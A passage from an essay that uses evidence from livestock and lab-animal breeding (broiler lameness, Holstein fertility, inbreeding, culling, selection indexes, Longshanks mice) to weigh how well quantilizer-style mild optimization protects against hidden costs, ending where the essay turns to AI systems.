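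Santos, Widowski and colleagues (2022, *In pursuit of a better broiler*) ran a larger trial in Canada, with 7,216 birds from 14 strains kept in pens of 44 at the same density. Riber and Wurtz report that strains growing 44 to 48 g a day crossed an obstacle more often than strains growing 50 to 69 g. Strains that grew at similar rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that growth rate mattered more than other differences between strains.

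Weight and speed of growth both affect lameness. Riber and Wurtz describe a study of 13 strains in which lameness rose steadily with weight above a threshold of 1.25 kg. Birds that reached 2.7 kg in 54 days also scored about one point worse on a three-point gait scale than birds that took 81 days. Fast growth gives the young skeleton less time to develop, so a limit on slaughter weight alone would leave some of the harm in place.

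Changing the feed can produce part of the same benefit without any genetic change. When experimenters restricted the feed of one fast-growing strain so that it grew 48 g a day instead of 66 g, the birds walked better. In other trials, a low-energy diet reduced leg deformities, and cutting feed to 60% of what birds would eat freely reduced a bone infection that causes lameness. Much of the damage depends on how fast a bird actually grows, which can be slower than its genes allow.

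The DU6 mice responded in the same way. Müller-Eigner and colleagues switched some of them to lower-energy feed at 12 weeks, and their median lifespan rose from 325 to 374 days, closing about 15% of the gap with the controls. The simplest form of resource allocation theory predicts that heavily selected animals need more feed, but these mice and chickens did better with less.

Restricting feed causes its own problems. Broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens, have to live long enough to reproduce, and hens that become too heavy are less fertile. Farmers therefore restrict their feed to keep them well below the weight they would reach if they ate freely. Selection has made these birds hungrier, and Riber and Wurtz warn that restricting their feed can cause chronic hunger and frustration.

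Housing can matter as much as the strain for some problems. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* followed Ross 308 and Redbro birds on commercial farms with higher welfare standards. The slower-growing Redbro birds had healthier legs and fewer deaths, but only about 1% of either breed was clearly lame in the final week. Slower-growing strains aren't better on every measure. *Animal-based welfare indicators of 4 slow-growing broiler genotypes* cites research in which slower-growing birds had more breast blisters than fast-growing ones.

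If breeders had selected broilers less strictly since the 1950s, today's birds would grow more slowly and would probably walk better. But if breeders had continued this milder selection until the birds grew just as fast as today's, these trials give little reason to expect that their legs would be healthier. A limit on growth rate would have protected the birds under either strict or mild selection, but producing the same amount of meat would have taken more days and more feed.

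Breeders can also reduce the harm that comes with a given growth rate. Breeding companies report that leg health and growth have improved together since they began selecting for both, usually through a selection index, a weighted score of several traits. Companies have an interest in saying so, but Riber and Wurtz confirm that selection against tibial dyschondroplasia, a leg disorder, has made it less common in modern flocks. Fast-growing strains still tend to walk worse than slow-growing ones, so selecting for better legs has reduced the harm from rapid growth without removing it.

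## Dairy cattle: fertility under selection for milk

Dairy breeders added fertility to their goal while still selecting for milk, much as broiler breeders added leg health while still selecting for growth. But dairy breeders changed their goal and their pace at different times. US breeders selected almost entirely for milk until the 1990s, began to reward longevity in 1994 and fertility in 2003, and selected much faster from 2009. If harm depends mainly on how hard breeders select, fertility should have fallen fastest after 2009. If it depends mainly on what they select for, the fall should have slowed or stopped once fertility was part of the goal.

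### Forty years of selection for milk

The first national economic index for US dairy cattle, introduced in 1971, gave 52% of its weight to milk volume and 48% to butterfat, according to a USDA history (2026). Protein was added later in the decade, and the official indexes gave no weight to any other trait until 1994.

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that cows took about 30 days longer to conceive by the end of the same period. Both trends were almost linear, so each extra 1,000 kg of milk came with a delay of about six days.

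A University of Minnesota herd helps separate genetic causes of these trends from changes in feeding, housing and herd size. The university had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964 while continuing to select another for milk, and it managed both the same way. The selected line followed the national trends in milk and fertility, while the unselected line changed in neither. Management therefore can't be the main reason for the selected line's decline in fertility, although better feeding might have prevented some of it, since those cows were producing far more milk.

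A separate estimate comes from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates the national genetic evaluations. The Council reports that the time from calving to conception rose by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and it attributes 28 of those days, about 75%, to selection for yield.

The selected cows also had higher veterinary costs, which Ma and colleagues suspect reflect weaker immunity. Survival is harder to interpret because farmers decide when most cows leave the herd. A farmer may sell a cow for beef because she is ill or slow to conceive, or because a better heifer is ready to replace her.

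The records also allow a rough estimate of the genetic correlation. The US measure of fertility is *daughter pregnancy rate*, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. One percentage point corresponds to about four days, so the 30-day delay equals about 7.5 points. According to USDA, the standard deviation of genetic merit among recent young Holstein bulls is 1.37 points for pregnancy rate and about 257 kg for milk. With these figures, the formula for the side effect per unit of gain gives a correlation of about −0.28.

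That calculation treats both trends as entirely genetic. Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* attributes 60% of the gain in protein yield since 1970 to genetics and the rest to management. If the same share applies to milk, and 75% of the fertility decline was genetic, the correlation becomes −0.35. Either correlation is moderate, but it produced a large decline in fertility because selection for milk went on for so long.

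Ma and colleagues looked for the genes responsible by comparing the DNA of selected and unselected cows. The regions that selection had changed contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rate more consistently than they did across the genome. They concluded that selection for milk had also spread harmful fertility variants located near the favored milk variants. But single genes that affect both traits could produce the same pattern.

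If linkage was the cause, slower selection might have helped by giving recombination more time. Generations averaged about six years, so there were only about seven in forty years. At a recombination rate of 5%, 70% of the useful copies would still be attached to the harmful variant after seven generations. A program at half the pace would need 14 generations for the same gain, and by then 49% would still be attached. Over the same forty years, the slower program would have lost about half as much fertility. For the same gain in milk, slower selection would have reduced the loss by less, or not at all if the cause was single genes that affect both traits.

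### The goal changes

USDA's history gives the relative weight of each trait in the national index, called Net Merit since 1994. The table groups the main ones.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Longevity and survival | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0% |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| 2025 | 39% | 19% | 6% |

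The rest goes to traits such as udder health, calving ease, body size and feed efficiency. The 2025 version, which is still in use, gives better scores to smaller cows that eat less, so it now penalizes some of the growth in body size that breeders favored for many years.

Fertility had some influence on the index before 2003, because cows that fail to conceive leave the herd early and so score poorly on longevity. Its direct weight has fallen since 2010. The weights reflect expected profit and change whenever prices change or a new trait accounts for part of an old one's value, so the fall need not mean that breeders care less about fertility. USDA assumes that fertility is worth 2.5 times as much in a version of the index for grazing herds, where every cow has to calve in the right season.

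### The pace changes

Before 2009, breeders judged a bull by his daughters' milk records, which meant waiting several years. Genomic selection lets them estimate his merit from DNA soon after birth. The annual gain from selection is

annual gain = i × r × σ_A / L

where i is the selection intensity, r is the accuracy of the estimated breeding values, σ_A is the standard deviation of the true ones, and L is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Genomic selection reduces L, improves r for young animals, and can raise i because DNA tests are cheap enough to use on many candidates.

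Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, measured the change in US Holsteins by calculating two quantities for each group of parents: the generation interval, L, and the selection differential, which is the parents' average superiority in Net Merit over animals born in the same year.

| Parents | Generation interval, 2001–2005 | Generation interval, 2011–2016 | Selection differential, 2001–2005 | Selection differential, 2011–2016 |
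|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.8 years | 3.1 years | $242 | $521 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | $183 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.2 years | 3.0 years | $123 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | $28 | $32 |

The annual gain, which is the sum of the selection differentials divided by the sum of the generation intervals, rose from about $27 to $87. Shorter generations account for a 1.4-fold increase and larger differentials for a 2.2-fold increase. Almost nothing changed among the mothers of cows, because a farmer needs most of the herd's heifers as replacements and can't be very selective.

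The increase probably exaggerates how much harder breeders were selecting. A larger differential can come from greater accuracy as well as from keeping a smaller fraction of candidates. Breeders in the 1990s were also selecting for somewhat different traits, so the parents they chose would score lower on a later index even if they had chosen strictly. But the pace of change clearly increased. Cole reports that the annual gain in protein yield almost doubled among Holstein bulls and the gain in fat yield rose by about 50%.

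### Did fertility recover?

The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding reports that some fertility traits in farm records worsened for a time, but all now show slight or considerable improvement. If fertility had continued to fall in proportion to yield, it would have fallen faster after 2009. The records reflect both genetics and management. UW–Madison Extension credits genomic selection with helping to stop the decline and says genetic merit for fertility is improving slowly but steadily.

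Until August 2026, the national evaluation showed the genetic merit of Holsteins for pregnancy rate as flat or still falling. A revised model now shows it rising. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) compares the two models' results for young bulls with DNA-based evaluations. Their daughters' expected pregnancy rate was 0.60 points below that of the reference population, cows born in 2020, under the old model and 0.67 points above it under the new one. The daughters were therefore expected to conceive 2.4 days later than the reference population under the old model and 2.7 days earlier under the new one.

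The old model treated the effects of some changes in farm practice as genetic. Farmers deliberately wait some weeks after calving before they inseminate a cow, and the old formula used a wait of 50 days for every herd. If a farm extends the wait to 80 days, its cows conceive about 30 days later even though their fertility has not changed. The new model uses each herd's waiting period in each year.

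The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes the two-year review behind this change. Under the old system, fertility evaluations fell for more than 55% of bulls at every update from December 2023 to December 2024, although about as many should be expected to rise as to fall. The Council tested the new model on seven successive updates, and Interbull, an international body, validated it. But one reason for the review was that genetic trends had moved in unexpected directions for traits that farmers were selecting for. The new trend's agreement with expectations is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if nobody had been looking for that agreement.

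Management could also explain much of the improvement on farms. Many farmers now use hormone programs that synchronize cows' cycles, so they can inseminate at a set time without checking which cows are in heat. They also use semen sorted to produce female calves, and beef semen for cows whose daughters they don't want to keep. According to Cole, ordinary dairy semen, female-sorted dairy semen and beef semen are now used in roughly equal shares of matings. These practices change which cows become pregnant, when they become pregnant, and which ones produce the herd's next generation.

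USDA's forecast for the 2025 Net Merit index predates the revised fertility model and assumes that breeders select on the index. Over a decade, the average Holstein's genetic merit is predicted to rise by about 700 kg for annual milk yield and nearly eight months for productive life. Pregnancy rate is predicted to fall by only 0.2 points, equivalent to less than one extra day between calving and conception. At the rate of six days per 1,000 kg seen between 1964 and 2004, the same gain in milk would have added about four days. This suggests that, for the same gain in milk, changing the selection goal removes most of the expected harm to fertility.

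### Intensity or goal?

The breeding goal explains the dairy records better than the intensity of selection does. Fertility fell for decades while breeders selected relatively slowly for milk, then stabilized or improved when they selected much faster for a broader index. An unselected line kept on modern farms would provide firmer evidence, as the Minnesota line did for the earlier period.

Faster selection may even have helped fertility recover. Daughter pregnancy rate has a heritability of only 2.9%, so a bull needs records from about 137 daughters for his fertility evaluation to reach 50% reliability. He needs about 15 for a trait with a heritability of 25%, which is typical of milk yield. DNA-based evaluations combine information from many thousands of cows, and UW–Madison Extension reports that they increase the reliability of fertility evaluations for young animals by 47% to 52% over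 evaluations based only on their parents. This accuracy helps breeders who want to restore fertility, but the same technology can lead to faster damage if they ignore it.

Norwegian breeders changed their goal sooner, adding fertility to the breeding program for Norwegian Red cattle in the early 1970s and resistance to mastitis, an udder infection, later that decade. The breed's milk yield continued to rise without a decline in fertility like the Holstein's. But Norwegian Reds also differ from US Holsteins in ancestry, yield, feeding and herd size, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the breeding goal matters.

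Ma and colleagues' genetic data provide weaker support. About 35% of the DNA markers they studied changed in frequency by at least ten percentage points during the first twenty years of selection, but only 10% did during the second twenty. Ma and colleagues suggest that breeders spread their efforts over more traits after 1985, which slowed the change in any one part of the genome. Random drift in the unselected line may account for some of the difference, because only the comparison for the first twenty years used that line.

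A broader goal still leaves out some traits. Misztal and Lourenco's *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection* lists informal industry reports of shorter teats, more calf deaths, greater sensitivity to heat and weaker disease resistance since genomic selection began. These reports are not measurements, but they fit the pattern in the simulation by Gowane and colleagues, where an unselected fitness trait declined as production rose. The US index did not include heifer calf survival until 2021. USDA notes that the index gives animal welfare no monetary value of its own, so a welfare problem counts only if it costs the farmer money through a trait in the index.

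### Inbreeding in Holsteins

Inbreeding is the clearest remaining cost of fast selection. Young and Seykora (1996), in *Estimates of inbreeding and relationship among registered Holstein females*, estimated from pedigrees that average inbreeding in US cows rose only from 4.7% for those born in 1970 to 5.1% for those born in 1990. Over the same period, the average relationship between randomly paired cows nearly doubled, from 5.2% to 10.2%. If mates are no more closely related than random pairs, their offspring's inbreeding coefficient is half that relationship, which would have been 2.6% in 1970 and 5.1% in 1990. The observed level was higher than this in 1970, so breeders were evidently still mating close relatives, but it matched in 1990 because they had stopped. Stopping kept inbreeding nearly level while diversity fell, and breeders could not do it a second time.

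Recent figures are higher.

- The trade publication The Bullvine reports that Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2024 averaged 9.99%, with an increase of about 0.38 percentage points a year. It knows of no official US average in the same form.
- Dairy Herd Management's *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels* reports that 76% of cows born in 2011 were between 3.15% and 6.25% inbred, while 82% of calves born in 2018 were between 6.25% and 12.5% inbred.
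- DNA measurements, which also detect inbreeding from ancestors missing from the pedigree, rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016 in North American Holsteins, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*.

If Canadian generations average about 3.7 years, as US ones do, an increase of 0.38 points a year implies an effective population size of about 32. Hoard's Dairyman, a farming magazine, reports a slower rate of 0.25 points, which would imply about 48. Holsteins number in the millions, yet by this measure they are losing diversity about as fast per generation as the Virginia chicken lines, which had 14 fathers each.

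Inbreeding rises much faster per year now than in the 1980s, when it rose by only about 0.1 points a year, but there is no sign that it rises more per unit of genetic gain. Dividing the 1980s rate by the annual gain of about $20 in the early 1990s gives 0.5 points of inbreeding per $100 of Net Merit. Dividing the recent rates by the recent annual gain of $87 gives between 0.3 and 0.4 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and partly from different countries.

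French cattle also show that genetic gain can speed up without faster inbreeding. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls born before and after genomic selection began. Annual gain increased by 71% in the Normande breed, 50% in the Montbéliarde and 33% in the Holstein. The Holsteins lost diversity faster than before, but the other two breeds did not, even though their gains accelerated more. Differences in how breeders chose and used their bulls may explain this.

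### What inbreeding costs

*Genomic Analysis of Inbreeding Depression on Productive Traits* cites a study of Holsteins in which each additional percentage point of inbreeding, measured from DNA, was associated with 1.72 more days to conception and a 0.82% lower conception rate. If inbreeding caused these differences, its rise from 12% to 15% between 2011 and 2016 would have added about five days to the time to conception. That is about one day per year, faster than fertility declined from 1964 to 2004. Fertility on farms has not fallen that fast, so either the association overstates the effect of inbreeding or better genes and management have more than offset it.

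For livestock in general, *Impact of Genome‐Wide and Regional Inbreeding on Semen Production Traits* reports a smaller median loss, 0.13% of a trait's average for each percentage point of pedigree inbreeding. At that rate, an animal that is 10% inbred would lose about 1.3% in a typical trait. The loss per point was about five times as large in Latter and Robertson's slowly inbred flies, but their competition test combined several traits, so small losses in each could add up.

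The Bullvine estimates that each point of inbreeding costs $22 to $24 over a cow's life, in 1999 dollars. Inbreeding rises by 0.38 points a year, which adds about $9 to the lifetime cost per cow with each new year's calves, or perhaps $17 at today's prices. The annual genetic gain of $87 is several times larger. Hoard's Dairyman likewise reports that gains in Net Merit outpace the losses from inbreeding.

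These averages are based on the assumption that the losses continue in proportion. Cole told Hoard's Dairyman that "we don't know how much is too much" and that performance could erode slowly or crash. Averages also don't show particular recessive defects, such as the HH1 variant that Chief's descendants spread.

Choosing bulls slightly less strictly would sometimes pay for itself. The geneticist Chad Dechow told Dairy Herd Management that breeders "refuse to use bulls that are not the best" and hesitate over a good bull whose Net Merit, the estimated lifetime profit he passes to an average daughter, is $50 lower. A less related bull would make up the $50 if he reduced his daughters' inbreeding by about two percentage points at 1999 prices, or slightly more than one at today's prices. Less strict selection would not bring this benefit if the second-best bulls came from the same families as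 the best, as they often do in Holsteins.

### Would a slower pace have given breeders time?

The best argument for slower selection is that breeders may discover a hidden harm before it grows large. Suppose US breeders had selected for milk at half their actual pace from 1964. By 2004, milk yield would have risen by about 2,500 kg instead of 5,000 kg, and cows would have needed about 15 more days to conceive instead of 30. If breeders had then adopted an index that kept fertility stable, they could have gained the other 2,500 kg with little further loss of fertility. The slower program would then have reached the same yield with about half the harm, but only because breeders corrected their goal partway through.

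But the slower program does less harm only if breeders correct both programs on the same date. A loss of 15 days is harder to notice than a loss of 30. If breeders act only once fertility has fallen by 30 days, the slower program reaches that point in 2044, with the same gain and harm as the faster one.

Breeding was slow, with bulls' fathers averaging around seven years old, but this did not lead to a quick correction. Fertility was already falling in the 1960s, and the national index did not include it until 2003. Lack of data was not the main obstacle, since the Council could later trace the decline back to 1960, but until 2003 farmers had no national genetic evaluation showing which bulls had fertile daughters. Because so little of the difference in fertility between cows is inherited, a farmer whose herd had poor fertility had good reason to suspect management first. Misztal and Lourenco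 point out that better management can also compensate for genetic losses, which makes them harder to see. Farmers also had an incentive to favor milk, since it was their source of income.

A fast pace creates a different problem when the harm appears late in life. A bull's first daughters are born when he is about two, and the Council now waits until 36 months after a cow's birth to use her pregnancy records. The first evidence from his daughters about his effect on fertility is therefore available when he is about five. In 2001–2005, fathers of bulls were on average 6.8 years old when their sons were born, so breeders could use that evidence in choosing them. In 2011–2016 the average was 3.1 years, and the sons were old enough to be fathers themselves by the time the evidence was available.

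For fertility, DNA testing fills most of this gap, because records from older cows show which markers are associated with poor conception. But it cannot predict problems in a trait that nobody records. If selection is making calves more sensitive to heat, for example, breeders may choose two generations of bulls before the first affected cows have had a full working life.

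## Ways to protect fitness without weaker selection

US dairy breeders largely stopped the fall in fertility by changing what they selected for, while selecting faster than before. Breeders can also discard the least fertile animals or limit how closely the parents are related. All of these methods allow strict selection on the target trait, but each requires information that a quantilizer doesn't need.

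### Culling the least fertile animals

Frankham, Yoo and Sheldon (1988), in *Reproductive fitness and artificial selection in animal breeding*, selected fruit flies for resistance to alcohol, measured by how long a fly took to become inebriated. They chose parents on this trait alone in some lines, and in others they also discarded four of every 20 selected females for low reproductive fitness. After 25 generations, both sets of lines had gained about the same resistance, but the lines without culling had a significantly lower competitive index. The culled lines were as fit as the unselected controls and the original stock.

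Because the gains were similar, culling had the advantage whether the lines were compared after equal time or at equal gain. The experiment had no mildly selected lines, so it doesn't show how much fitness milder selection would have preserved.

Culling reduces gain only slightly because it uses only a small part of the available selection. Suppose a breeder has 100 hens and needs 16 mothers. Taking the best 16 on the target trait gives a selection intensity of 1.52. Taking the best 20 and then discarding the four least fertile lowers the intensity to 1.40, if fertility is unrelated to the target trait. If the breeder selects males as strictly as before, total gain falls by about 4%, which is too small a loss for most experiments to detect.

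The idea came from the poultry geneticist R. S. Gowe, who proposed in 1983 that the heritability of fertility is close to zero among the best 80% to 90% of animals and moderate among the rest. Most of the differences between a good hen and an excellent one would then be due to luck, while a very poor hen would be more likely to have two copies of a harmful recessive variant. Discarding the worst hens would therefore remove harmful variants, while selecting for excellent fertility would achieve little.

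If fertility is more heritable at the low end, it should be easier to breed for low fitness than for high fitness. *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical?* (Frankham 1990) tested this using 30 studies in which experimenters had selected in both directions on traits such as litter size, egg production and mating speed. In 24 of them, the response was larger toward low fitness. Realized heritability averaged 0.173 for upward selection and 0.259 for downward selection.

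The asymmetry appeared in 15 of the 18 studies whose unselected controls were as small as the selected lines, and so about as inbred. This is evidence against inbreeding as the explanation, although inbreeding could produce the same pattern because it lowers fitness in every line. The asymmetry may also develop only as selection changes gene frequencies, and Frankham called for direct comparisons of parents and offspring to settle this.

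Gowe also culled chickens for low fertility and hatchability while selecting them for egg production. *Selection for reproductive traits in white egg stock using independent culling levels* reports that these lines still reproduced well after about 30 years, although they were 21% to 36% inbred. In that paper's own experiment, Schmidt and Figueiredo selected two lines of laying hens for five generations and discarded about 10% of families for poor fertility or hatchability. At the end, fertility was 93.8% in both selected lines and 94.4% in an unselected control line. Neither poultry program included a line selected the same way without culling, so the fly experiment is stronger evidence.

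Culling whole families can also expose healthy carriers of a recessive lethal, because fewer eggs hatch when two carriers mate.

Culling, such as rejecting pigs that react to halothane, works best against variants that are already common. Removing every animal with two copies of a variant lowers the variant's frequency from 30% to 23% in one generation, but a variant that starts at 1% falls only to 0.99%.

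Culling is a poor substitute for having enough parents. Frankham, Smith and Briscoe (1993, *Effects on heterozygosity and reproductive fitness of inbreeding with and without selection*) mated brother and sister flies for seven generations. All 20 lines selected for reproductive fitness survived, compared with 15 of 20 lines without selection. But the surviving lines in both groups were less fit than the original stock, and fitness did not differ significantly between the groups.

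Culling the least fertile animals would also slow the gain more if the target trait itself reduced fertility, because those animals would tend to have the best scores. The flies selected with culling gained as much alcohol resistance as the others, which suggests that resistance did not directly cause most of the harm.

### Weighting the hidden cost in a selection index

When the target trait and the hidden cost share genes, a selection index can favor the animals that combine them best. Take the earlier example in which each unit gained in X lowers Y by 0.24 units. The breeder now ranks animals by

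I = X + wY

where w is the weight on Y. A higher w gives an animal more credit for a good Y. The additive genetic variance is 25 for X and 9 for Y, and the genetic covariance is −6. One generation of selection then changes the traits by

change in X = i × (25 − 6w)/σ_I

change in Y = i × (−6 + 9w)/σ_I

where σ_I is the standard deviation of the index. The table assumes that Y has a phenotypic standard deviation of 6, that non-genetic influences on the two traits are independent, and that the breeder keeps the top 10%.

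| Weight on Y | Change in X per generation | Change in Y per generation | Change in Y once X has gained 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.4 | −1.05 | −4.8 |
| 1/3 | +4.0 | −0.53 | −2.6 |
| 2/3 | +3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.0 | +0.47 | +3.2 |

A weight of one-third halves the harm per generation and reduces the gain by 8%. The breeder could also halve the harm by selecting less strictly on X alone, but would have to keep about 45% of the candidates and lose half the gain. For the same gain, the milder rule would not reduce the harm.

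A weight of two-thirds on Y keeps Y from changing. Breeders call this a *restricted index*. The required weight is the genetic covariance divided by the genetic variance of Y, with the sign reversed. Here it reduces the gain in X per generation by 19%, so X takes 5.6 generations to gain 20 units instead of 4.6. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the genetic correlation. If the correlation were −0.8 instead of −0.4, holding Y steady would reduce the gain by 69%.

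To set the weight, the breeder has to measure Y and estimate its genetic covariance with X, and selection can change that covariance. If it went from −6 to −8.6 in the example and nothing else changed, Y would decline under the old weight of two-thirds, but by about 60% less per unit of gain in X than if the breeder selected on X alone.

Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, modeled ten generations of selection with a fixed index weight, using the same four types of genes as Bohren and colleagues. In general, the restriction lasted only when a single gene affected the restricted trait. The modeled genes had large effects, and Mortimer and James expected the restriction to last longer with many genes of small effect. They also cite a 1977 experiment in which Eisen selected mice for weight gain while trying to hold feed intake steady.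 This worked for four generations, but then feed intake began to change along with weight gain. Re-estimating the index weight each generation could prevent this, but would require more records.

An index is also less suited than culling to preventing harm from rare recessive variants. It gives as much weight to an improvement from good to excellent fertility as to an equal improvement from terrible to poor, though Gowe's hypothesis implies that the difference between good and excellent is mostly luck. Schmidt and Figueiredo mention a commercial poultry program that maintained fertility for 13 generations with an index of 18 traits. Its egg-laying rate improved only a quarter as much as in Gowe's lines, though the two programs differed in other ways.

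### Long legs without heavier mice

The Longshanks experiment selected against a genetic correlation. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014, *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*) bred mice for a longer tibia, or shin bone, but unchanged body mass. The genetic correlation between tibia length and the cube root of body mass was 0.40 and 0.48 in their two selected lines, so selecting for long tibiae alone would have produced heavier mice.

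The researchers ranked the mice within each family by tibia length, and then by tibia length divided by the cube root of body mass. The male and female with the best combined ranks became parents. The researchers could apply this rule with a scale and an X-ray machine, without estimating the genetic correlation.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of 20 generations in which 15% to 20% of the offspring became parents. Tibia length rose by 5.27 standard deviations in one line and 4.81 in the other, or about 13% in both, while body mass fell by 1.5% and 3.7%. With Marchini and colleagues' heritability estimates, the formula for correlated responses predicts that the same gain from selecting on tibia length alone would have made the mice about a fifth heavier. The ranking rule prevented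 that increase, which milder selection on length would only have delayed.

Selecting against the correlation between leg length and body mass slowed the gain in leg length. The experiment favored mice that were light for their leg length. Marchini and colleagues calculated what would have happened over the first 14 generations if selection had favored heavier mice just as strongly. Their model predicted tibiae 25% and 22% longer in the two selected lines, compared with 18% and 13% under the actual rule. Body mass would have risen by more than half. Selecting on tibia length alone would have given intermediate results.

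The rule protected body mass but not the bones. *Selection for longer limbs in mice increases bone* describes tests in which a machine bent tibiae until they broke. Longshanks bones withstood about the same bending force as control bones, but they were stiffer and more brittle, and took only about half as much energy to break. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers had to exclude bones that bent too far for the machine without breaking, which made up a third of the control bones but only about 15% of the Longshanks bones.

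The inside of the bones had also changed. Farooq, Leussink and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical and trabecular morphology is altered in the limb bones of mice*, measured the spongy bone near the knee, a mesh of fine struts that supports the joint. Bone filled 38.9% of this region in controls but only 23.2% and 20.2% in the two selected lines.

Longshanks tibiae grow about 15% faster than control tibiae at their peak and stop growing at the same age. Farooq and colleagues suggest that rapid growth may leave bone more fragile, though they did not prove it. If they are right, a milder selection rule would have produced equally fragile bones by the time the tibiae reached the same length. To prevent the harm, the breeders would have had to add bone structure to their ranking or stop at a shorter tibia.

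### Limiting relatedness among parents

*Optimum contribution selection* deals with inbreeding directly. The breeder decides what share of the next generation's genes each candidate should supply. If cᵢ is the share from candidate i and aᵢ is its estimated breeding value, the problem is to

maximize Σ cᵢaᵢ, subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼθᵢⱼ ≤ K

The shares can't be negative, and each sex must supply half of the genes. The *coancestry* of two animals, θᵢⱼ, is the probability that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, descend from the same ancestral copy. It is one-half for an animal paired with itself and one-quarter for full siblings, if their parents are unrelated and not inbred. The double sum is the average coancestry of the chosen parents, weighted by their shares. It equals the expected inbreeding of their grandchildren if their offspring mate at random. K is the highest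 level the breeder will accept.

Suppose the best eight of 12 bulls are full brothers, with breeding values from 10.0 down to 9.3 in steps of 0.1. The other four are unrelated, with values from 9.2 down to 8.9. The table covers only the bulls.

| Bulls used equally | Average breeding value | Average coancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Best 4, all brothers | 9.85 | 0.31 |
| Best 8, all brothers | 9.65 | 0.28 |
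| All 12 | 9.45 | 0.14 |
| Best 2 brothers and best 2 unrelated bulls | 9.55 | 0.16 |

Doubling the number of bulls from four to eight barely reduces coancestry, because the extra bulls are also brothers. Using two brothers and two unrelated bulls nearly halves it, but their average breeding value is 0.10 lower than that of the best eight. To get a similar reduction by lowering the cut-off, a breeder would have to use all 12 bulls. With the full calculation, the breeder can do better still by using some bulls more than others.

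A quantilizer's fraction q limits how much any one animal is used, but inbreeding still depends on which animals pass the cut-off. Optimum contribution selection limits inbreeding directly and lets the strictness of selection vary. Because its constraint applies to the whole set of parents, it covers harm from inbreeding, which Taylor's bound for individual animals leaves out. However, it may use an outstanding bull more than the quantilizer's cap would allow, so it protects less against harm that a single copy of a gene can cause.

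The breeder needs a pedigree or DNA data but doesn't need to know which harmful variants the animals carry. Like a quantilizer, the method protects against costs the breeder hasn't identified, but it only covers those that come from inbreeding. It doesn't prevent correlated responses. If heavier birds have worse legs, choosing heavy birds from many families still produces worse legs.

The Longshanks breeders used a simpler version, choosing the best mice within each family and never mating siblings. Castro and colleagues found that the number of variable DNA positions fell by about 13% in 17 generations, and that selection contributed almost nothing to the loss. Diversity fell by a similar amount in the control line, where the experimenters chose parents at random. But selection within families ignores genetic differences between families, so it gives up more gain than calculated contributions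 would.

### Can fitness stand in for costs nobody has named?

Culling and index selection work against a hidden harm only if breeders measure the harm or something that reveals it. Breeders would not cull for brittle bones, for example, unless they already suspected the problem. A quantilizer is meant for cases where nobody knows which harm to look for. Breeders might also catch some unsuspected harms by measuring reproductive fitness, because a problem with almost any organ can leave an animal with fewer surviving offspring.

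The alcohol experiment gives some support to this idea. Frankham and colleagues culled only the females with the lowest fitness, but the lines kept their fitness in a later test of competition. If that test resembled Latter and Robertson's, it also reflected male mating success and larval survival, so a rough check on female reproduction seems to have protected traits the breeders didn't check. Rejecting only the worst females also avoids turning fertility into another target to maximize.

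The main weakness of culling on fitness is that fitness depends on where it is measured. In a chapter of *Adaptation and Fitness in Animal Populations* (van der Werf, Graser and colleagues, 2009), the geneticist Stuart Barker warns that animals may rank quite differently for fitness in another environment. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* describes 23 populations of fruit flies kept in comfortable conditions for 50 generations, with effective sizes from 25 to 500. In those conditions, some of the large populations became fitter. In harsher conditions meant to resemble the wild, fitness in every population was 64% to 86% below that of controls. A breeder who had culled on fitness only in the comfortable conditions would have had no warning of this in the large populations.

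Farming practices hide harm in similar ways. Artificial insemination lets a turkey that can't mate appear fertile. Farmers restrict the feed of broiler breeders, so the parents' fertility is little evidence that offspring that eat freely will have sound legs. A caged mouse with brittle tibiae may raise as many pups as any other. The test also misses harm that begins after an animal has bred, as it did in the FL2 mice, whose later litters did not count toward selection.

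An animal's fitness record is also a noisy measure of its genes. Barker puts the heritability of survival and fertility in livestock at 5% to 15%. This would be less of a problem for culling if, as Gowe hypothesized, records are most informative about the genes of the worst animals.

Fitness is therefore a good proxy for inbreeding depression and for harmful variants that reduce reproduction under test conditions, but a poor one for pain, late-life disease and weaknesses that good housing conceals. A quantilizer's bound covers these harms in principle, but it becomes useless after a few generations.

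Breeders can learn more about fitness by testing a sample of animals under harder conditions than the farm provides. For example, if turkey breeders had let some males mate naturally in every generation, they could have seen mating begin to fail while the birds were still much lighter.

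## How far the breeding evidence carries over to AI systems

A breeder may need decades to find out what harm a selection rule does, but AI researchers can run a similar experiment in days. They can optimize one imperfect score to different degrees and check the results against a better measure of what they want.

### Quantilizers in three games

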